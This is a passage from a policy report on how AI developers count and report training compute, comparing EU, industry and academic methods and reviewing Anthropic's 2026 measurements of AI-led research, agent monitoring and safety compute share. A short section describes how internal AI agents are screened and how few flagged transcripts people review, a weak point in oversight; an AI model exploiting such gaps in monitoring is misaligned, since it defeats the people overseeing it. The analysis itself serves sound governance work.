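All of these utilisation rates are within the normal range. A company that expects 40 per cent and gets 30 crosses the threshold five days late, and below about 22 per cent the run ends without crossing it. If a pilot asked companies to report on the day they pass the threshold, the deadline would depend on the number they can least predict. It makes more sense to base reporting on the planned total compute.

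### How far apart the two methods are

The two estimates for the mock run agree because the example was built that way, but real estimates agree less well. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one from each method, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They want companies to report both estimates and take an average. They recommend the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex, but this inconsistency hardly matters, because the two means differ by less than 2 per cent when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4.

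Whether a company averages the two estimates at all matters more, because it can determine whether a run crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the model formula gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run and the chip formula gives 1.26 × 10²⁵. The geometric mean is 1.06 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. But the European Commission lets a company choose any method, provided that in its best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 per cent, so the company could use the model formula alone, report 9.0 × 10²⁴ in good faith and stay below the threshold.

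If a pilot can collect only one figure, the one from the chip method is easier to ask for. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't reveal the size of the model or the dataset, which companies guard more closely than their utilisation. The form that Mulani and Whittlestone designed in 2023 already has fields for most of the inputs, but not for utilisation. But the chip method can't show what each operation was for, and if two processes share a chip, the company can't easily separate their use of it. This is a serious limitation when the rules count only some kinds of work.

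### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and then learns from the good ones. Generating an answer requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per active parameter for each token, while learning from it takes the usual six. But a model may generate many answers for each one it learns from, and some techniques search through very many possibilities before selecting one.

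AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues calculate that choosing each move during training took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, about 540 times as much as the 10¹¹ FLOP used to learn from it. They count both as training compute. The games reflected how well the program played at the time and would have been little use for training a different program, so producing them was part of training.

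The European Commission doesn't specifically mention the compute a model uses to write answers during training, but its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and writing answers plainly does. The Commission excludes the compute for training a reward model, a separate model that scores the answers. The Frontier Model Forum has no rule on any of this, so a company following its brief could count only the compute used to update the model.

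Compute used after pre-training used to matter little to the count. It matters more now that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model in those later stages, according to Erben and colleagues. They acknowledge that outsiders know little about how other companies divide their compute. They would also let a company skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. With a split like DeepSeek's, almost all post-training compute could go without detailed tracking.

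### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material written by another model. The European Commission counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for samples the developer discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

Writing the samples can take a lot of compute. If the model that writes them is the same size as the one trained on them, and the samples are equally long, writing 100 samples takes 200 units (two operations for each parameter and token) and training on ten of them takes 60 (six operations for each). The company would report 260 units under the Commission's rule and 60 without it.

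Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data whenever other developers could reuse the data. They compare generating it to making any other dataset, and point out that a company can store synthetic data for years and train several models on it. Companies also buy synthetic data, or assemble it from models whose compute they can't know. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the EU's AI Act poses a difficulty for their position, because it lists the generation of synthetic data among the activities that count.

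Under the Commission's rule, a company can lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, although this doesn't change what the model can do. Under the alternative, a company can lower its reported total by moving more of its work into data generation, even as its spending on compute rises. For a pilot meant to measure how much compute went into a model, the second problem seems worse. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't address synthetic data.

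### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". If the company in the mock report distilled its new model into a student with 2 × 10¹⁰ parameters, using 10¹³ tokens, training the student would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the teacher processed every token to generate the predictions the student is trained to match, its forward passes would add 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train the student. Including the teacher's own training would bring the total to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

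Only the last of these totals would pass a threshold of 10²⁵, and neither European document supports it. The European Commission expressly excludes the training of the parent model, but its rule on synthetic data appears to include the teacher's forward passes, since their outputs are normally private. Erben and colleagues count those passes when the teacher supplies "soft labels", the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, but not when it writes text, which they treat as reusable synthetic data. They list distillation as an unsolved problem, and the Frontier Model Forum has no rule for it.

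Leaving the teacher model's training out of the student model's compute count does little harm if the same company trained the teacher and reported that run. But if the teacher came from a company outside the scheme, the pilot has no information about it, and the student could be far more capable than its reported compute suggests.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, normally takes little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the largest Llama 3 model on example answers took 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1 per cent of its pre-training compute. The Allen Institute for AI later trained the same model to prefer better answers over worse ones, which took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly one part in 80,000 of the pre-training compute. If the developer freezes some of the parameters, each frozen parameter requires four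 operations per token instead of six.

Everyone who addresses fine-tuning counts its compute, but they disagree about when a fine-tuned model becomes a new model. The European Commission treats everything a company does to a model after pre-training as part of the same model, even after release, so the total keeps growing. A model that starts at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and receives another 10²³ every month reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in five months. By contrast, a Californian bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model if the fine-tuning alone took more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains.

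The Frontier Model Forum accepts that one pre-trained model can have many variants above the threshold, and proposes that the developer report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. It argues that assessing every variant would be very expensive and give officials little more information. This argument is reasonable for lengthy evaluations but less convincing for a FLOP figure, which takes a few minutes to update.

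### Failed runs and preparatory experiments

The Frontier Model Forum, the European Commission and Erben and colleagues all leave out compute used on discarded branches, because nothing from them ends up in the final model. The Commission also excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research and failed attempts at making synthetic data. Evaluations and red-teaming don't count either.

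The rule is hard to apply because developers sometimes average the parameters of several branches, so a branch that looked like an experiment can end up contributing to the model. The company cannot know whether that branch's compute counts until it makes its final decision, which may come long after it has filed its first estimate. Crashes are a smaller problem. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours reduced utilisation during the training of Llama 3 by only about 1 per cent.

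### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips can work with numbers of different lengths. The common 16-bit format stores each number in 16 binary digits, and the shorter 8-bit format typically lets the same chip perform twice as many operations per second. All three documents reject counting an 8-bit operation as less than a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues reason that if two models have the same total number of operations, the one with longer numbers performs only marginally better.

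The format still affects the calculation, because the company has to use the chip's peak speed for that format. If the company in the mock report trained in 16-bit format but took the 8-bit speed from the data sheet, it would report 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For chips that run several processes in different formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the speed of the shortest format, accepting that this may overstate the total.

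They also make one exception that a pilot should not copy. For experimental models whose parameters use only one bit each, they suggest replacing the 6 in the formula with a number as low as 0.16. They base this on the energy used per operation, which is about 38 times lower, but the formula is meant to count operations. Applied to the mock run, the change would cut the total to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold, even if the computer had performed just as many operations.

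### Runs split across sites

A company can connect several data centres and train one model across them. If the mock run used 10,000 chips in South Wales and 10,000 elsewhere, each site would perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations and neither would reach 10²⁵. None of the three documents has a specific rule for this, but all of them count compute per model, not per building, so the company should add the sites' operations together. Erben and colleagues mention that a notice might include details of the network in such cases. A pilot's rules should state explicitly that training one model across several sites counts as one run, as does training that moves from one compute provider to another.

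The documents differ on how to count compute when a company trains separate models and then joins them. If a developer combines ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into one mixture of experts and trains it a little further, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts the result as one model "with all the resulting computation", or about 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission also includes the compute behind any existing parameters that go into a model. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10²⁵, because they doubt that combining models adds much new ability. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, but have seen no sign that anyone does. The two totals differ by a factor of ten, which is more than any error in utilisation could produce.

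### When a developer can know

Erben and colleagues describe the stages in which a company usually learns the size of its training run. Three to twelve months before training, it plans its data centres and knows the maximum compute it could have, but little about how much one model will use. One to three months before, it has a design and a rough number of parameters. Two to six weeks before, it trains small versions to see how performance changes with size, which makes its compute estimate much more accurate. Between two weeks and a few days before, it commits the chips and settles the plan. After that it can measure actual use, but it knows the exact total only when training ends.

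They recommend a first notice when the company commits the chips, because it then has a reliable estimate of the compute and has not yet spent most of the money. They are less clear about the date, putting it anywhere from a few days to four weeks before training. The European Commission wants companies to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run starts and, if the estimate reaches the threshold, to give notice without delay and within two weeks. Under that limit, if the company in the mock report committed its chips on 25 March, it could give notice as late as 8 April, a week into the run.

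The month of notice that Mulani and Whittlestone propose would fall earlier, while the company is still testing small versions of the model. Officials would have more time, but the compute figure would be less certain. It would be sensible for them to accept a range, like the expected and maximum totals in the mock report, and to ask for a correction when the company commits chips to the run.

Some runs become reportable only after they have started. Suppose the company had planned 13 days of training, or 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and then added three days of training on code, which raised the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The company should report when it decides to extend the run, because it then knows that the run will cross the threshold. The European Commission therefore expects companies that start below the threshold to keep monitoring their use of compute. Some developers may also move to continuous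 training, in which they update a model indefinitely and no single run begins or ends. Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers give notice when they commit to a training programme that they expect to pass the threshold within a set period.

### One run, four totals

Now suppose that a second company joins the pilot, and that the pilot's terms ask for "training compute" without defining it. The company pre-trains a model, improves it through reinforcement learning in which the model writes ten answers for each one it learns from, and uses private text that an older model wrote. It also abandons one branch. The figures are invented, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

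| Work | Compute used | Pre-training only | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Learning from answers | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Writing the answers | 2.0 | 0 | No rule | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Private synthetic text | 3.0 | 0 | No rule | 0 | 3.0 |
| Abandoned branch | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14.1 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 12.6 |

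The total for the Forum assumes that the company leaves out whatever the brief doesn't mention. The company could honestly report any of these totals, and the highest is 1.8 times the lowest. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, it files a report only if it happens to use the Commission's counting method. Otherwise officials don't learn of the run and have no figure to correct later.

Even if every company filed, officials could draw false conclusions. If this company reported 7.0 one year and 12.6 the next, they might think its runs had nearly doubled in size when only its accounting had changed. If it reported 7.0 while a competitor with an identical run reported 12.6, the competitor would appear to need closer attention.

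A pilot could avoid most of this by adopting the Commission's definition for the threshold. Companies that sell large models in Europe already have to make that count. The pilot should also ask companies to report the compute for each kind of work separately, with the method and utilisation used to calculate it, so that officials could recalculate the totals under another definition. This takes some extra bookkeeping, especially where different processes share chips, but Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of its compute already, because compute is so expensive.

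## What could reports on single runs reveal?

Governments can already look up the estimated training compute of many AI models in a free database published by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. The database covers more than 3,500 models, and the estimates are based on public information. A reporting pilot is worthwhile only if it improves on these estimates. That is not hard for the largest commercial models, because their estimates are now very rough or missing.

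### How outsiders estimate compute

If a developer publishes a FLOP figure, the institute copies it. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the size of the model and its data, because the chip method usually requires a guess about utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to these methods, works through the chip method for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had written that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. The chip's peak speed is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit format, and the guide assumes 30 per cent utilisation:

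2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.30 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

When a developer publishes too little for either method, the institute can estimate training compute from test scores. It takes models with known training compute, fits a curve of their scores against compute, and finds the amount of compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. This works best when the developers used similar techniques. The method assumes that compute predicts capability, so the guide tells researchers to leave these estimates out of any analysis that tests this assumption.

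Each entry in the database has a confidence label that represents a 90 per cent range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" a factor of 10, and "Speculative" a factor of 31. The label describes the least certain of three values (compute, model size and amount of data), so the compute figure may be more certain than its label indicates. The labels are also hard to assign. The guide labels the figure for GPT-4 "Speculative" because it comes from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run, but a table of models that Epoch AI published in 2026 lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the label "Likely".

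### What developers still disclose

OpenAI left training compute out of its GPT-4 report in 2023, and such omissions have since become common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers' openness, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But few leading closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, have a published FLOP figure.

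Even outside estimates are missing for several 2026 models. Epoch AI's table, which includes models released up to May, has no compute figure for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark. It does have one for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure marked "Speculative".

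People sometimes guess at how much compute a training run used. For example, the forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates from the hardware available in 2024 that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, probably took 10 to 25 times the compute of GPT-4. But there is no known public FLOP estimate for a closed frontier model of 2026.

OpenAI has disclosed a little about GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said the training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. It gave no duration or FLOP total, so outsiders know less about this run than they knew about ImageGPT. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) gives the chip count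 inconsistently, with 100,000 GPUs in the headline and 100,000 server racks, each holding 72 GPUs, in the text. The headline is right, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of GPUs.

### How much an exact figure would help

Anyone can try the chip method on Astra. The PC Gamer article identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell type, which peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit format and twice that in 8-bit format. Epoch AI's guide gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical utilisation for large runs. This example assumes the run lasted between 30 and 120 days, which is only a guess. The table below starts with these ranges and then adds three invented facts of the kind a company could report.

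| What is known | Lowest total | Highest total | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips of this type | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 13 |
| The run also lasted 90 days | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 |
| It also used 8-bit format throughout | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 |
| Utilisation was also 38 per cent | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1 |

The chip count alone is not enough to tell whether Astra took less than half the compute estimated for Grok 4 or five times as much. The length of the run would narrow the range most, but companies rarely publish it. When Epoch AI studied how long training runs last, it could find or estimate the training time for only 38 leading language models released since 2020.

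Accuracy matters most when a run is near a threshold. Epoch AI's table estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the entry "Speculative". If the label applies to the compute, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁷, which is to say well below the European threshold of 10²⁵ or far above the 10²⁶ used in President Biden's order. If OpenAI reported the same number to within 30 per cent, as the European Commission asks, the range would shrink to between 4.6 × 10²⁵ and 8.6 × 10²⁵, and officials would know that the run had passed the European threshold but not the American one.

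### Notice, numbers and places

The public learned how many chips OpenAI had used for Astra on the day the release began. Some officials may well have known earlier. Under the 2023 design, they would have received the planned figure about a month before training, along with the company's forecast of what the model could do. At that stage, the figure is useful mainly for comparing the run with the developer's previous one. Forecasts from earlier models are probably a fair guide if the new run is twice the size, but officials should trust them less if it is twenty times the size, because it would be much further beyond anything the company has tested.

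Reports would also produce a count of large runs, including those for models that never go on sale. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed new releases from companies known to have enough chips and searched public leaderboards for scores as good as those of the weaker models known to have passed that level. Neither search can find a model that a company keeps to itself. Such counts will probably miss more models over time. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, and warns that this is likely an undercount because developers document a model less carefully once it is no longer among the largest.

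The site and the provider can be hard to work out from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Someone watching a SpaceX site could therefore credit a run to the wrong company. The size of a site also reveals little about which runs take place there. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's summary, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in three weeks, or 17 times in a year, but it could also be used all year to answer customers' questions.

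Reports would also show how fast the largest runs are growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. That long-run figure is fairly solid because the errors in many estimates partly cancel out. The figure for the latest year is less reliable because it may depend on two or three models. If the largest run grew fivefold and the estimates for both years were rated "Confident", each could be off by a factor of 3. In the worst case, the growth could look like a 45-fold rise or a fall of nearly half. A company that counts the same way each year would measure growth much more accurately, even if its method were slightly wrong, because it would make roughly the same error in both years.

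Reports on single runs could show officials how much of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of that growth since 2018, but runs can't keep getting longer forever. If developers stop lengthening them, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster. To see these changes, officials would need a form with separate fields for chips and duration, because a figure for total compute combines the two.

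### Does more compute mean a more capable model?

All of this would matter much less if compute had little to do with what a model can do, and GPT-5 doesn't fit the usual pattern of more compute producing a better model. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

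The explanation lies in post-training, the stages of training that follow pre-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they found methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and these methods made extra post-training unusually productive. In Epoch AI's simplified example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same overall performance for $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold reduction in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test. OpenAI could presumably have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and time, and it was under pressure from competitors.

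A compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could have required OpenAI to report GPT-4.5 but not the stronger GPT-5. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* says that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. Using the estimate for GPT-4 above, that is about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5 used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Both figures are uncertain enough that the two models may not have fallen on opposite sides of it, but they easily could have.

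GPT-5 is not an outlier, either. Epoch AI's table also lists each model's score on the institute's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. For scale, GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Label | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142 |
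| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148 |

On these figures, gpt-oss-120b was trained with less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute but scores 15 points higher. DeepSeek-R1 matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute. Grok 4 was trained with more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scores slightly lower. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-4, the weakest model in the table, but not three much stronger ones.

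Distillation or synthetic data from larger models may account for some of this apparent efficiency, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large in every case. A government worried about what a model can do also has little reason to care where the ability came from.

Compute is still informative, because more of it produces a better model when a developer keeps its methods roughly the same. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compares the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. The method changed with GPT-5. Epoch AI expected the break from larger runs to be short, because developers were expanding post-training so quickly. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of pre-training compute,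 it would catch up in eight months, and expanding it further would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's statement that Astra was its largest run fits the prediction. According to Axios, Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, so in this case the largest run produced the model that most needed watching.

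### The threshold as a filter

Critics of compute thresholds have objected that better algorithms make any fixed number out of date, and that small specialised models can be dangerous too. Supporters mostly agree. Sastry and colleagues list both problems among the limits of governing AI through compute, and give specialised military systems as an example of the second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that training compute is an imprecise indicator of harm, but argues that a threshold should work as a filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Officials would then judge the danger by other means, such as evaluations.

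Reporting is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. If a huge run produces a mediocre model, the company has only had to fill in a form and an official has only had to read it. Reporting is a much weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, since officials can't take a closer look at a run they have never heard of.

The usual remedy is to keep updating the threshold, but there are reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, while the compute used in the largest runs grows by a factor of five. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ to keep covering every model with that ability, but rise to 2.5 × 10²⁶, 225 times the lower figure, to keep covering only the largest runs. The lower threshold would cover many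 developers who are far from the frontier, and the appeal of the 2023 proposal was that it would exempt them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and says that policymakers should be ready to change what is measured as well as the number. The higher threshold seems right for a small pilot, but a participating company could also agree to report any model, however little compute it took, that does better on a dangerous-capability test than the models it has already reported. The company could report such a model only after testing it, so there would be no early notice, but a model below the threshold would otherwise not be reported at all.

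The reports would help to settle how quickly training efficiency is improving. Outsiders struggle to measure this for closed models because they lack reliable compute figures. A government that received the exact FLOP total and evaluation results for each run could calculate it directly. If a company needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score on hacking exercises and only 10²⁵ a year later, its compute requirement would have fallen to a quarter. That would give officials evidence for moving the threshold. However, companies tend to change their tests from year to year, so the pilot would have to ask them to keep a few the same.

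### What officials could do with a report

The most practical use of early notice is to prepare the testers. A government institute that knows in March about a model due in July can build new tests, hire a specialist in whatever the company expects the model to be good at, and agree with the company on access to the model. Officials could also warn those who will have to defend against the model. For example, if a company forecasts a large improvement in hacking ability, officials could tell the bodies that protect hospitals and banks, without naming the company, so that they could start fixing old weaknesses months before criminals can use the model.

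If a run's reported compute and forecast didn't match, officials would have reason to call the developer. If OpenAI had filed a report on GPT-5, officials who expected a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have seen one perhaps fifteen times smaller, with a forecast that the model would beat GPT-4.5. They might have learned about the change in training methods before the model was finished. A small run with a high forecast is arguably more interesting than a big run, because competitors may soon be able to get the same results cheaply.

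The address would let security officials check how well a site protects the model's weights from theft, if the site is in their own country. This is a serious limit for Britain. British officials could raise a report on a run in Texas with their American counterparts, but would have no right to inspect the building.

Before training ends, neither the company nor the government can be sure what the model will be able to do. Officials couldn't tell from the FLOP figure how the company would use the model or whether its safeguards would work. They would hear nothing about runs at companies outside the pilot, and they would need a way to verify the reports they did receive. They would also see only part of what a participating company does with its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training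 runs of the models it released.

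## Should companies report single runs or all their compute?

Reports on single runs would have left out most of the research compute OpenAI used in 2024. Much of that compute presumably went to experiments, in which researchers test a new algorithm or mix of data before committing to it. Companies also use compute to generate and filter training data, and increasingly to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, such as writing code and launching experiments.

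The European Commission's rules count some of this work, such as generating private synthetic data, toward the compute of a later run. They exclude discarded experiments and most of the research done by people and agents.

There is now some evidence that this hidden part matters. From August to October 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied Anthropic using internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia, which summarises the findings, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speedup by October, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. These estimates are uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times. Still, an official who had only the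 FLOP totals would have had no reason to suspect a speedup. The test results in the same reports might have hinted at one, but they would not have shown its cause.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project wants companies to delay the arrival of more capable models, which he calls "pacing". He argues that if they delayed only their training runs, their researchers would keep finding better methods, and the next run would use all of them at once. He calls this build-up a "software overhang" and adds that someone could steal the unused methods in the meantime.

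An overhang would also be a problem for the 2023 pilot, even though the pilot was not meant to slow anyone down. If a company spent a year on heavy research without a large run, officials would have no reports from it when it was about to make an unusually big advance.

### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers some of what a run report leaves out: how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute.

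For the first measurement, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how much AI took part in each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated it on the scale. By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

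Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude also did the grading, which is an obvious weakness. The index describes types of work, so nobody can convert the 26 per cent into an amount of compute.

The second measurement covers the roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic tracks how much of their activity it monitors, how quickly it reviews that activity and how often it escalates a case. Software screened every action beforehand and blocked more than 21,000 of roughly a billion that month, or about one in 47,000. According to 凤凰网, a second system, which reads the records afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed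 the 50 or so with the highest priority. Since people reviewed only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, the oversight depends heavily on how well the software ranks them.

The third measurement is the compute allocation disclosure, a snapshot of 13 to 20 July. Safety work used about 6 per cent of the compute for AI R&D, and about 12 per cent of the compute for R&D led by AI. Safety work here includes alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and evaluations.

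Press accounts disagree about what Anthropic's 12 per cent figure measures. Aditya Soni of Reuters (in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*) and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) both give it as the safety share of AI-led research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead gives it as AI-led work's share of all R&D compute. Bloomberg (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*) reports that 6 to 12 per cent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Ghaffary seems to have confused safety research with the monitoring of agents, but she agrees with Soni and Infobae that both numbers describe safety, so their reading is very likely right. If so, AI-led work used at most about half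 of Anthropic's R&D compute, because 12 per cent of any larger share would exceed the 6 per cent that safety research used overall.

Anthropic called its figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it had counted that work as capability work. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so 6 per cent of the compute could represent a larger share of the people and effort. It expected the figures to change if companies agreed to slow down together.

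A single week is also a small sample. Suppose a company normally uses 100 units of research compute a week, 8 of them on safety. If it starts a training run that uses another 60 units a week, its safety share drops from 8 to 5 per cent even though its safety work hasn't changed. A company that publishes one snapshot could choose a flattering week, although there is no sign that Anthropic did.

The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing covers a longer period. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, went on training, research and internal use. If 6 per cent of that went to safety, safety research received about 4 per cent of Anthropic's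 total compute. This figure is rough because it combines one week's usage with six months' spending.

No other developer was known to have published a comparable breakdown by the end of November 2026. OpenAI published a different measure that month, log-perplexity, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. OpenAI gave the scores of its models after pre-training, and Microsoft then reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test set and the same way of splitting text into tokens.

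These scores measure the results of pre-training. They leave out everything developers add later and how a company divides its compute. But their publication shows that companies will sometimes release sensitive numbers. OpenAI acknowledged that the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, and decided that shared safety measures were more urgent.

### A disclosure every two weeks

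Anthropic designed and carried out its own snapshot. On 10 November, Lifland proposed regular "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which companies would divide their compute into categories such as AI R&D, safety R&D and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the result. A week later, his colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) set out how this could work in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They intend the disclosures to support a cap on research compute, but a company could publish them without accepting a cap.

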